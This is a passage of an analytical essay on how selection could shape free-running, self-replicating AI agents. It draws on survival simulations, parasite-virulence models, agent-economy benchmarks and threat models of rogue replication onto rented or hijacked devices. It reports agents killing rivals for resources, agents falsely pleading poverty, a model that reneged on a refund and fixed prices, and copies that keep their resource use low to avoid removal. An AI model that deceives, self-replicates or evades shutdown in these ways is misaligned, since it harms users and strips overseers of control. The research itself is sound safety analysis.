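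The usual objection is that the models were imitating human stories. Fiction is full of starving people who fight over the last of the food, and the instructions mentioned dying and killing. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human writing, although they still call it a survival instinct. They found similar behaviour when they replaced "kill" with milder words. The game sentence is better evidence for the objection, because adding one sentence should not make an instinct mostly disappear. The behaviour disappeared in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with so few trials some of these differences could be due to chance.

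Whether a behaviour is imitation matters less to selection than to psychology. A copy that empties a stranger's account because characters in novels do so gets the same money as one that does it because it wants to live. If one sentence in the instructions can turn the behaviour on or off, that sentence is a heritable difference, because a successor inherits its parent's instructions. But the experiment didn't test selection. All the agents in a run used the same model and instructions, so there were few differences for their offspring to inherit.

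Another test in the study made agents choose between surviving and completing their task. The researchers told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps and placed a deadly poison zone in the way. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when they had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it every time. Among free-running copies, those that turned back would last longer, unless someone restarted the obedient ones.

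#### Being cheap

Killing a neighbour is an unusual way for software to get resources. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tested something closer to an agent's real expenses. Five agents, each running on a different small open-weight model, answered multiple-choice questions for energy over 30 rounds. Each call to a model cost

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens it wrote and S is its size in billions of parameters. An easy question paid 200 units, a medium one 500 and a hard one 800, and agents that answered the same question correctly split the reward. An agent with no energy shut down until another gave it some.

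When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three models of about four billion parameters survived all 30 rounds in all five runs. The eight-billion model was active for 14 rounds on average and the nine-billion model for five. Under the formula, a token uses only 1.5 times as much energy for a nine-billion model as for a four-billion one. The nine-billion model's larger problem was that it wrote about 10,000 tokens a round, more than twice as many as the smallest models. It gained only 0.38 units of energy for each unit it used.

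With the size penalty removed, every agent survived. This doesn't show that size alone had decided survival, because removing the penalty also made survival easier for all the agents by halving the price of a token for the small models and cutting it by two-thirds for the largest.

Agents could also spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one agent did, four times across all the runs. No agent gave energy away in the competitive version. When Hansen and colleagues changed the goal to the group's total energy, one small model spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to restart the larger models, and it shut down at some point in two of the five runs. Because donating reduced the donor's own chance of survival, selection among separate lineages would remove that kind of generosity unless the restarted agents returned the help or were close relatives.

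The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues also favoured agents that wrote less, even though those agents did the job worse. Low running cost is probably the trait with the most consistent support in these experiments. A small model that costs little to run can be copied more widely and fits on machines that nobody watches closely, though low cost isn't dangerous in itself.

#### Crime and survival

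The longest of these simulations, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had many more choices than in the other simulations, with more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing, punching and arson, which the town's rules forbade. They could die by running out of energy or by a vote of the others. In each of four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture of models.

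Emergence AI, the company behind the project, sells AI systems to businesses. Fortune (2026) gave the crime count for the Grok town. Gizmodo reported that Gemini's total was higher and that the GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they neglected the tasks they needed to do to survive.

| Town | Thefts, assaults and arson | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
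| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 183 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 |

Crime was not linked to survival, since some peaceful towns survived and others died out, and the same was true of violent towns. These figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues ran each several times and report that the overall pattern held. Four of the towns also each used a single model, so differences in how well the models managed energy could easily hide any benefit from stealing.

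The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, while the town's records showed that it still had some. The crime count does not include this way of getting resources, which takes much less effort than arson. If free-running copies developed a similar habit, it would probably do better than open theft, because people who give money to an agent that seems needy rarely report it.

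The agents' behaviour also depended on their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived with other Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. A trait that varies this much with an agent's neighbours is harder to select for, because the parent's behaviour poorly predicts its successor's.

### Why a copy might spare its host

A copy that lives on someone else's machine or money has a host in the biologist's sense. People used to think parasites would always evolve to be harmless, because a parasite that kills its host loses its home. In the early 1980s, the scientists Roy Anderson and Robert May showed that this isn't generally true. Their argument starts from the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

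R = β / (μ + α + γ)

β is the rate at which the host infects others, μ is its normal death rate, α is the extra death rate from the infection (the parasite's virulence), and γ is the rate at which it recovers. If β stayed the same whatever the virulence, the best α would be zero. But a parasite that multiplies more inside its host often spreads faster and also kills sooner. Where both happen, an intermediate level of harm can produce the most infections.

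The best-known case is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to kill rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, usually in under two weeks. Mosquitoes carried the virus from skin sores on one rabbit to the next, so a rabbit that died quickly infected few others. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected wild virus for years and tested it on laboratory rabbits. Within a few years of the release, the most common strains killed 70% to 95% of these rabbits, in about three to four weeks. The mildest strains stayed rare because rabbits recovered before infecting many others.

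The rabbits evolved too. A strain that killed 90% of the wild rabbits from one area killed only about a quarter of those born there after seven epidemics. A mild virus doesn't last long enough in a resistant rabbit to spread, so selection began to favour more virulent strains again. Peter Kerr and colleagues reported in 2017 that viruses collected in the 1990s were again highly lethal to laboratory rabbits, which had no resistance. Virulence fell and then partly recovered, and even after selection had favoured sparing the host, the most common strains of the early years still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

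The same trade-off would apply to a copy that runs on a machine without its owner's permission. Suppose it uses a share x of the machine. More computing power lets it find new machines faster, but with diminishing returns, and it also makes the owner more likely to notice. One simple version is

R(x) = 0.05√x / (0.01 + 0.04x)

where the top is the number of new copies a day and the bottom is the daily chance of removal. The 0.01 is the chance that the owner wipes the machine for unrelated reasons. All the numbers are invented. A copy that uses the whole machine has an R of 1.0, and one that uses 4% of it has 0.86. The best share is 25%, which gives 1.25. Some malware that mines cryptocurrency already limits its use of a victim's processor for this reason, though its authors planned the limit and selection didn't produce it.

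Two changes to the example favour greedier copies. While many machines are unoccupied, the fastest-growing variant has the advantage, and it uses about 39% of each machine. More frequent routine wiping has a larger effect. If owners wiped their machines every 25 days on average instead of every 100, a copy would have less to lose by attracting attention, and the best share would rise to 100%. Even that variant would have an R of only 0.63, so every lineage would die out, but a less thorough policy could leave a surviving population that was greedier than before.

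The trade-off restrains a copy only if harming the host harms the copy. An agent that stores its files with several hosting companies loses little when one machine fails, so it could use up each machine and move on. An agent that pays its hosting company with money from fraud doesn't depend on any particular victim either, and its victims can't switch it off.

### Could people and AI be selected together?

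How a parasite moves between hosts affects how harmful it becomes. A parasite that passes only from parent to child needs its host to have children, so selection favours milder forms. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, argues that people and AI could reach a similar arrangement and then become a single evolutionary unit.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates selection among groups with an experiment on bacteria. His group filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every two days they kept 30 of the wells and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well within 35 rounds. When they kept the wells whose colour was closest to yellow, which requires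 both strains, the mixture lasted. Selection among wells overcame the green strain's advantage within them because the experimenters made the two strains pass to new wells together.

Society could create the conditions for selection to act on pairs of people and AIs. If every child received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices, these pairs would vary, reproduce and inherit traits. Selection could then favour pairs that worked well together, and each partner would come to depend more on the other. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop this idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*

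Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, also considers AI lineages that reproduce on their own and then form partnerships with people, as free-living microbes once did with the ancestors of our cells. He expects the partners' interests to diverge at times, so the partnership would need a way to punish cheats. Even a successful partnership could turn out badly for people. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they made the AI.

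Feral copies don't meet the main condition for this, because nothing ties a copy's successors to its host's children. A copy that starts a successor every 50 days would go through about 180 rounds of copying in a human generation of 25 years, so selection among copies would change them long before selection among host-copy pairs had much effect. Rainey's own example of transmissible cancer seems closer. In Tasmanian devils, a tumour that arose from one animal's cells now spreads between animals by biting, and evolves as a separate lineage that harms its hosts and has never become their partner.

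Rainey's account fits AI under human control, for instance in companies, much better than it fits free-running copies. He suggests that if a firm's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, people could copy the system to start new firms that resembled the old one. Market competition might then select among combinations of firms and AI, and favour staff who complied with the system's decisions.

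### When helping people pays

Arguments like these are mostly verbal, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to that in 2023. Responding to Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why anyone would draw such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when biology and economics have plenty of them. He wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that people can use contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do when they can't watch an employee's every move.

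In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), Cowen considers the selection pressures on AI relatively benign. In animals, a mating preference can spread even if it makes the chooser worse off. For example, some women may prefer unfaithful men because their sons will also have many children. Cowen sees nothing comparable in AI, since customers buy the next version only if the last one pleased them. He does mention flattery as a likely result, and he worries about what armies might do with very obedient models. His argument depends on there being a customer, and a feral copy that runs on stolen computing power doesn't have one.

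*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two kinds of AI copy and includes an assumption similar to Cowen's first. Aligned copies spend some of their resources on helping people, while self-directed copies spend everything on their own replication. If the help simply makes people richer and better able to run AI of every kind, selection doesn't favour it, because self-directed copies benefit without contributing. For selection to favour helping, people have to direct some reward to the copies that helped.

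In the model, selection rewards traits that get a copy restarted after a failure. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop many of them at once. If people restart the helpful copies first, a lineage with some helpful copies loses less in a round with such a fault.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can outweigh the cost. In a normal round, a self-directed copy leaves two successors and a helpful copy leaves 1.5. One round in ten brings a shared failure, after which people restart half the helpful copies and 5% of the others. If a fraction f of the lineage helps, its average growth per round, measured in logarithms because growth multiplies from one round to the next, is

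G(f) = 0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(0.05 + 0.45f)

| Share of copies that help | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 30% | 47% |
| All | 34% |

The best share is 30%. Help sets the lineage back slightly in most rounds but saves it from near-extinction in a few.

Selection favours helping only if people are good at telling helpful copies from self-directed ones. For each unit of f, a lineage's first few helpful copies lower G by 0.225 through slower copying in normal rounds and raise it by 0.1(u/v − 1), where u and v are the shares of helpful and self-directed copies that return after a failure. Helping therefore raises G on balance only if u is more than 3.25 times v. With u at 50%, selection would favour no help at all once mistakes pushed v above about 15%. Self-restarting would also remove the advantage if it brought back another 15% of each kind, raising u from 50% to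 65% and v from 5% to 20%.

Lo and Zhao find both limits in their full model, a minimum accuracy and a maximum on AI's ability to restore itself. They also find that the conditions for helping can stop holding over time. Lineages may invest in restarting themselves. Even if they don't, the AI population can outgrow the supply of human attention. If people can restart 1,000 copies after a failure, they can save half of 2,000 helpful ones but only 5% of 20,000. People may also stop checking which copies helped, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Fewer checks lead to less help from AI, which gives people even less reason to check.

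In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population can shrink even while AI does some things that benefit people, because its other activity can harm them more. If AI can't restore itself, the shrinking population eventually weakens AI too, and AI never drives human numbers to zero. If AI can grow without people, the model doesn't guarantee that humans survive. Lo and Zhao also find that helpful behaviour established through human restrictions tends to erode after the restrictions end.

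An unhalted copy is close to the worst case on each of these points. It can restart on another host when one shuts it down, so it gains almost nothing from people restoring it, and going feral frees it from its owner's restrictions. This prediction comes from a stylised model in which a single number represents the lineage's behaviour and people respond in a few simple ways. Still, it gives a reason to expect less help from copies that are harder to switch off, without assuming that they want anything.

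Payment could take the place of restarts. Lo and Zhao find that rewards aimed at helpful copies can make a whole lineage helpful, under a condition similar to Hamilton's rule in which the accuracy of the rewards replaces relatedness. Suppose helping costs a copy of Pilcrow five dollars a day, and customers pay it ten dollars more when they recognise the help. If they recognise it 80% of the time, the copy gains three dollars a day by helping, and if they recognise it 40% of the time, it loses one. But the customers who cover its server bill are shops, and they pay for whatever sells their goods. A variant that misleads shoppers with invented, flattering claims about the products might therefore earn more than an honest one.

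## Whether copies can keep themselves running without people

The shops that buy Pilcrow's work also pay its server bills, so their preferences still affect which variants last, even though Ana no longer keeps track. People currently supply the hardware, electricity and money that free-running copies need, but they can do this without deciding what the copies become, just as house mice have lived on human grain for thousands of years without anyone choosing which mice would breed.

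A copy's survival depends on how much choice people have about supporting it. A patron who pays an agent's bills can stop at any time and for any reason. Customers can also stop buying, but they judge only the work and may never learn that the agent has copied itself. Someone whose computer a copy uses without permission has no choice until they notice.

Some researchers expect agents to support themselves without human funding. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives that name to AI systems that can pay for their own operation and extend it. An online essay, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, argues that self-funding agents would develop better tools and strategies and pass them to their descendants. In its scenario, one agent soon has thousands of descendants. Two thousand copies of Pilcrow, each costing twenty dollars a day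 to run, would have to earn about $14.6 million a year.

### What one copy costs

The memory that a model's weights need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Pilcrow's weights take up 13.5 gigabytes and the text the model is working on takes a few more, so both fit on one gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In 2025, online marketplaces rented out such cards for roughly 30 to 70 cents an hour. Ana's twenty dollars a day comes to 83 cents an hour, which is above that range but leaves some money for storage.

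The most capable open models cost far more to run. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Hintze's estimate of $100 to $200 for two days on a data-centre chip is about $2 to $4 an hour, and the table applies that price to chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Newer chips have more memory, so a copy would need fewer of them, but each costs more to rent.

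| Model | Weights at four bits | Machine | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Pilcrow) | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming card | $0.83 | $20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | Eight 80 GB chips | $16–32 | $380–770 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB | 24 chips of 80 GB | $48–96 | $1,150–2,300 |

Suppose Pilcrow charges ten cents to correct a product description. One copy then needs 200 paid jobs a day to cover its rent. If each job takes 1,000 tokens and the card produces thirty tokens a second, the copy could do about 2,600 jobs a day. That is far more than it needs, so its difficulty is finding enough customers.

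The copy must also save money to start a successor, which needs $300 for rent if it takes 15 days to find customers. Starting one every 50 days, as in the earlier example, adds $6 a day to the parent's costs, so the parent needs an income of $26 a day. The copy that advertises earns $30 a day and can afford this, but the two copies then need a total of $40 a day just to keep running. If the second copy finds no new shops and takes half of its parent's customers, each earns $15 a day and loses $5. The number of copies that can support themselves therefore depends on how much people will pay for the work, however easily the copies can duplicate their files.

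A copy can avoid most of the rent by buying tokens from a company that hosts open models. At two dollars per million tokens, a day of 200 jobs would cost Pilcrow 40 cents, and its scaffold could run on a very cheap server. Renting a whole card costs fifty times as much, mostly for capacity that sits idle, but no company could then cut the copy off from its model. In the simulated markets described earlier, selection favoured agents that were cheap to run. If it did the same here, many free-running copies would end up buying tokens from companies that could refuse to sell to them.

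### Agents that run shops

The best-known test of whether an agent can run a business is Vending-Bench, published in 2025 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, which involves emailing suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. In the first results, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same task. But every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and few of those runs recovered.

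A later version covers a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 with about $4,400. Subtracting the starting money leaves about $20 a day for Opus 4.6 and $11 for GLM-5. Twenty dollars a day would just cover the rent on Pilcrow's gaming card, but GLM-5, like GLM-5.2, needs a server costing at least $380 a day. To cover that, GLM-5 would have to run about 35 vending machines at once. One server could probably handle that many conversations, but the agent would also need 35 good locations.

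Opus 4.6 also cheated after Andon Labs told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay, and when several agents ran competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to fix prices. The simulated customers had no way to sue or to warn one another, so the test probably overstates how profitable cheating would be in a real business.

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude run a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month, with real customers. The shop started with about $1,000 and lost roughly a fifth of it. Claude's mistakes included selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked. In December, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had largely stopped the losses, although staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. A free-running agent would meet the same kind of customer,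 and it couldn't pay to keep running if it gave its money away to anyone who asked.

The shop was still far from supporting itself. Anthropic supplied the premises, the model and most of the customers, and Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves. An agent that sells only text doesn't need people to stock shelves, but it competes with anyone else who can run the same model. Ana's customers could download Qwen3.8-27B and correct their own product descriptions, and the easier that becomes, the less they will pay Pilcrow to do it.

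### Agents that must pay to stay alive

Several projects have made survival depend on money. Marvin Tong of the blockchain company Phala Network developed Spore.fun, which gave agents rules for reproducing. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token. When the token's "fully diluted valuation" reaches $500,000, the agent can have two offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). The offspring inherit their parent's traits with changes, and unsuccessful agents destroy themselves, according to Phala. The agents run on Phala's servers in a secure part of the processor designed to stop even the server's owner from tampering with them.

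A valuation of $500,000 is the price of one token multiplied by the number that will ever exist, not $500,000 in income. If there are a billion tokens and the latest buyer paid a twentieth of a cent for one, the valuation is $500,000, although buyers may have spent only a small fraction of that. The money came from people, most of whom presumably hoped to sell at a higher price. An agent could therefore reproduce because its token became fashionable, even if its work was useless.

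*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun as an experiment in open-ended evolution, the continuing appearance of new forms, which Tierra and Avida achieved only for a while. One proposed explanation is that those worlds stalled because they were closed, whereas Spore.fun's agents deal with real markets and people. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) similarly attributes selection there to markets, online attention and contact with people rather than a fixed test. This is fairly close to the ecosystem scenario because nobody picks the parents. But buyers' tastes determine which agents reproduce, and reproduction stops if buyers lose interest.

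The Automaton project, which the programmer Sigil Wen released in 2026, ties survival to money more directly. Wen describes an automaton as an AI agent that runs continuously, improves itself and copies itself, under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agents hold cryptocurrency wallets and pay for their own computing. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in February that thousands were already running, trying to make money on prediction markets and by selling software. He also said that they used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes.

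Wen was promoting his own project, and his claims are more about what the agents spent than what they earned. Using up $1,000 of credits shows only that they can consume computing power. Prediction markets are a poor source of income for a whole population. Agents that bet against one another gain nothing as a group and lose money to fees, so the population gains only if outsiders lose to it. Wen also wrote that he had bought more servers for the project's hosting service, so a person was still supplying the machines.

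Other researchers have built the same pressure into an agent's design. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a language model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and gives the agent a budget that works like a metabolism. Such a budget can give an agent a reason to economise, but the agent still depends on whoever fills the budget.

#### Servers that rent more servers

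Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, worked out the finances of a self-copying population in more detail. Their agents are much simpler than language models. Each is a program that runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it decides whether to extend its lease or start another server. A program that is about to lose its server sends its remaining money to the richest program it can find. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server-rental marketplace.

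With €10,000 and no income, the population grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. Copying uses up a fixed sum faster. One copy of Pilcrow with $10,000 and no customers could run for 500 days, while ten copies sharing the money would last only 50. With simulated income, Dogariu and Pouwelse kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Such a population can therefore manage its money if it has income, though the researchers make survival conditional on income exceeding rent.

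They also gave each program an inherited trait called caution, c, which sets how many days of rent a parent must still have after paying for a child:

days kept = 60 × (1 + c)

The founder had a caution of 0.5, so it kept 90 days of rent in reserve. The lowest value, 0.35, required 81 days and the highest, 0.9, required 114. Each child's caution was its parent's, moved a fifth of the way toward 0.5, plus a small random change. A parent with a caution of 0.4 therefore had children averaging 0.42, and after five generations about a third of the original difference from 0.5 was left.

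Low-caution lineages reproduced faster while income was high. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious lineages to survive better when income paused, but the cautious lineages did not, so selection favoured low caution overall. A population of AI agents might likewise come to consist of copies that spend nearly everything on successors. It would grow quickly while income was high, but many copies could go bankrupt together if their customers stopped paying.

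Dogariu and Pouwelse describe the system as needing no human operator after the first server. However, every program checks an online code repository once a minute and installs any new version it finds there. This was convenient during development, but it lets whoever controls the repository rewrite or stop the whole population with one change. These servers are not yet unhalted copies, because a single authority can still switch them off. Dogariu and Pouwelse are developing a voting system to replace this arrangement.

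### Income from fraud

A copy that can't earn enough money might steal it. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered scams in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier and ask an employee to send money. It estimated that AI agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. The agents might have trouble renting large numbers of data-centre chips without a legal identity, but they could buy gaming cards, which METR estimated to hold about 10% of the computing power then used for running models. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

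With $200 million a year, agents could rent about 27,000 machines like Pilcrow's. But the 5% market share behind that figure was an assumption made for illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it. A share of 0.05% would pay for only 274 machines. Human criminals can use the same open models, and they already have bank accounts and accomplices. A free-running agent would have to compete with them and pay for its computing out of whatever it stole, but it would have no wages to pay and could survive on amounts too small to interest a person. METR's estimate is now two years old, and models have improved a great deal since then, but its weakest part was always the assumed market share, and that share is still unknown even though the models are better.

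When copies support themselves through fraud, this changes which people influence selection. Victims don't choose to support a copy, so pleasing them helps it only until they pay. Banks and the police have the most influence, and they select against copies that draw attention.

### Copies on other people's machines

A copy that runs on computers it has taken over pays no rent. The skills needed have advanced quickly in contained tests. In 2025, AISI found that the best models were good at obtaining computing power but poor at keeping access to it, and couldn't yet do every part of the job. In Palisade Research's tests, which Futurism reported in 2026, some models copied themselves to another machine when told to.

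The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who took no part in Palisade's work, told the Guardian that the test networks were "like soft jelly" compared with many real ones. Palisade had deliberately put weaknesses in them, and he expected even moderate monitoring to make a difference. He also said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new machine would be very noticeable. Pilcrow's 13.5 gigabytes would attract less attention, though still far more than ordinary malware. Neither objection applies to a copy that rents its machines, because it doesn't have to break in and hosting companies expect customers to move large files, but it does need money for the rent.

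In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that stolen computing power need not come from data centres, and that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They say such a population would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off, though it might take days to double in size. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

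According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server in those tests and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the target machines instead of copying itself. That matters for selection because the installed model was different and weaker, and none of the other open models tested could complete the sequence unaided. A lineage that depended on GLM-5.2 would end when someone switched off its server, however many small models it had installed. For now, the models that can do the whole job are too big for the cheap machines, and the smaller ones that fit can't do it reliably.

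Anthropic forecasts that this gap will close soon. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small self-copying models possible soon after. The earlier estimates by CAISI and Epoch AI point to a similar date. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and models that run on consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. However, both estimates measure general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on an index of many skills and still fail at a long task in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows.

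The speed of the machines would also limit such copies. Fifteen television boxes costing about $55 each, working together, ran a model of 26 billion parameters, about the size of Pilcrow's, at 0.39 tokens a second. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, or 34 product descriptions. Pilcrow needs 200 jobs a day to cover its rent on a gaming card. On stolen boxes it would pay no rent, the boxes' owners would pay for the electricity, and the 34 jobs would earn it $3.40 a day. It could also keep running without any customers, and selection would then no longer favor good work.

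A population running on such devices could be very hard to remove and still be unable to do much, because even a huge number of the devices would provide little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, a group of more than two million hijacked devices, would provide about as much as 40 H100 data-centre chips. Renting that many chips would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 a day at the prices used above, so each device's computing power would be worth at most a fifth of a cent a day.

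Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the forecast. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that could work out how to take over unfamiliar devices might run on many of them without any central service. Martin's criticism is reasonable for current hardware, since two million slow devices are a poor substitute for a data centre. Li's concern is persistence, which requires much less computing power than attacking anyone or running a business.

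Setting up each new device also takes a long time at these speeds. Anthropic estimated that a nine-billion-parameter model running on the television boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model working on a new device, and a 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. Ordinary malware can start working on a new machine within seconds. A copy that spent two days on each device could set up at most about fifteen a month, and fewer if owners unplugged some of its boxes before it had finished.

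## How fast selection would change a population of copies

The time a copy needs to set up a successor also limits how fast selection can act. In biology, generation time is the average time between an individual's birth and the birth of its offspring. For an agent, it runs from the start of a copy to the start of that copy's successors. Weight files copy quickly, but that alone does not mean agents could go through many generations in an hour.

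### What sets the generation time

Pilcrow's 13.5 gigabytes take less than two minutes to send over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, and 18 minutes over one a tenth as fast. The 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro take about three hours over the faster connection. But the successor needs a machine to run on, and a copy that rents machines must save the money first. If K is the money that a successor needs, e is what the parent earns in a day and c is what it spends in a day, the number of days it has to save is

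T = K / (e − c)

A copy of Pilcrow that earns $30 a day and spends $20 takes 30 days to save the $300 it needs for its successor. Sending the file adds less than 0.01% to that time.

T depends on what an agent has left after rent, so a small difference in income makes a large difference in how often it can copy itself. A variant that earns 10% more, or $33 a day, saves $13 a day instead of $10 and can start successors 30% more often. One that earns 10% less saves $7 a day and has to save for 43 days instead of 30.

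Copies on hijacked devices don't need to save for rent, but Zhou and Freeman estimate that even a small model on cheap television boxes would need more than a day to set up each new device. A doubling time of 30 days is therefore a reasonable approximation for copies that pay rent, and a doubling time of one day is slightly shorter than the estimate implies for copies on hijacked devices.

### How long a variant takes to spread

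Suppose ordinary copies grow at a rate r and a variant grows at r + s. The ratio of variants to ordinary copies then grows at the rate s, whatever r is. If x is the variant's share of the population and x₀ is its share at the start, then after a time t

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) + s t

The left side is the log-odds of the variant's share, which rises by s per unit of time. The odds are 1 to 999 at a share of 1 in 1,000 and even at a share of one half, so the variant takes ln(999)/s, or about 6.9/s, to grow from the first share to the second.

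A population that doubles every 30 days grows by about 2.3% a day, so a variant that grows 10% faster has a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.23% a day.

| Population doubles every | Variant grows | s per day | Time from 1 in 1,000 to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% faster | 0.23% | 8 years |
| 30 days | Twice as fast | 2.3% | 300 days |
| 1 day | 10% faster | 6.9% | 100 days |
| 1 day | Twice as fast | 69% | 10 days |

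The quieter variant of Pilcrow, with its s of about 0.8% a day, would need a little over two years.

These times assume that s stays constant, which gets harder to believe the longer they are. A population that doubled every 30 days for eight years would double about a hundred times and end up with more copies than there could ever be machines. Even the 300-day case, starting from 1,000 copies, ends with about two million, which would cost some $40 million a day to run at Pilcrow's prices. Real populations would stop growing long before that, and the effect on s depends on what stops them. If hosts remove both kinds of copies faster and at the same rate, both growth rates fall by the same amount and s doesn't change. If the copies run out of customers or machines, they start fewer successors, so an advantage in copying gives a smaller s. Suppose that in a full population only 1% of copies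 disappear and get replaced each day. A variant that wins 10% more of the replacements then has an s of 0.1% a day, and needs 19 years to go from 1 in 1,000 to half.

A fast-growing population can reach its maximum size before selection has changed it much. A thousand hijacked devices that doubled daily would reach two million, the size of the Kimwolf network, in eleven days. In that time, a variant that grew 10% faster would go from 1 in 1,000 copies to only about 1 in 500, while one that grew twice as fast would make up half the population. Most copies would still resemble the one that started the outbreak, unless some variant was much better at spreading.

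### Waiting for a useful variant

The variant also has to exist. Let N be the number of copies and u the chance that a copy acquires a useful, heritable change in one generation, so that N × u useful changes appear per generation. Most of them disappear by chance, because a host may remove the first copy that carries the change before it has any successors. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the chance that a single new variant survives and eventually takes over as about

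2s/ρ²

where s is now the advantage per generation and ρ² is the variance in the number of successors that copies leave. In the standard model ρ² is close to 1, so the chance is about 2s. The average wait for a variant that will succeed is therefore roughly

1/(2Nus)

generations. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* simulates evolution in much the same way, by drawing a random waiting time until the next useful mutation and then deciding by chance whether it spreads or vanishes.

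A variant that grows 10% faster in a population that doubles every 30 days has a selection coefficient (s) of about 0.07 per generation. The wait for a useful variant to appear depends on how many copies there are and how often useful changes occur.

| Copies (N) | Useful changes per copy per generation (u) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 590 years |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 years |
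| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |

The values of u are guesses, and the real one could fall outside this range. Random changes to program code almost never help, but a language model that rewrites a page of instructions might improve them quite often. The variance, ρ², could also be far from 1. If one copy in ten leaves ten successors and the rest leave none, ρ² is 9 and every wait in the table is nine times longer. That may well describe agents better than the standard model does, since a few copies might find rich customers while most go bankrupt.

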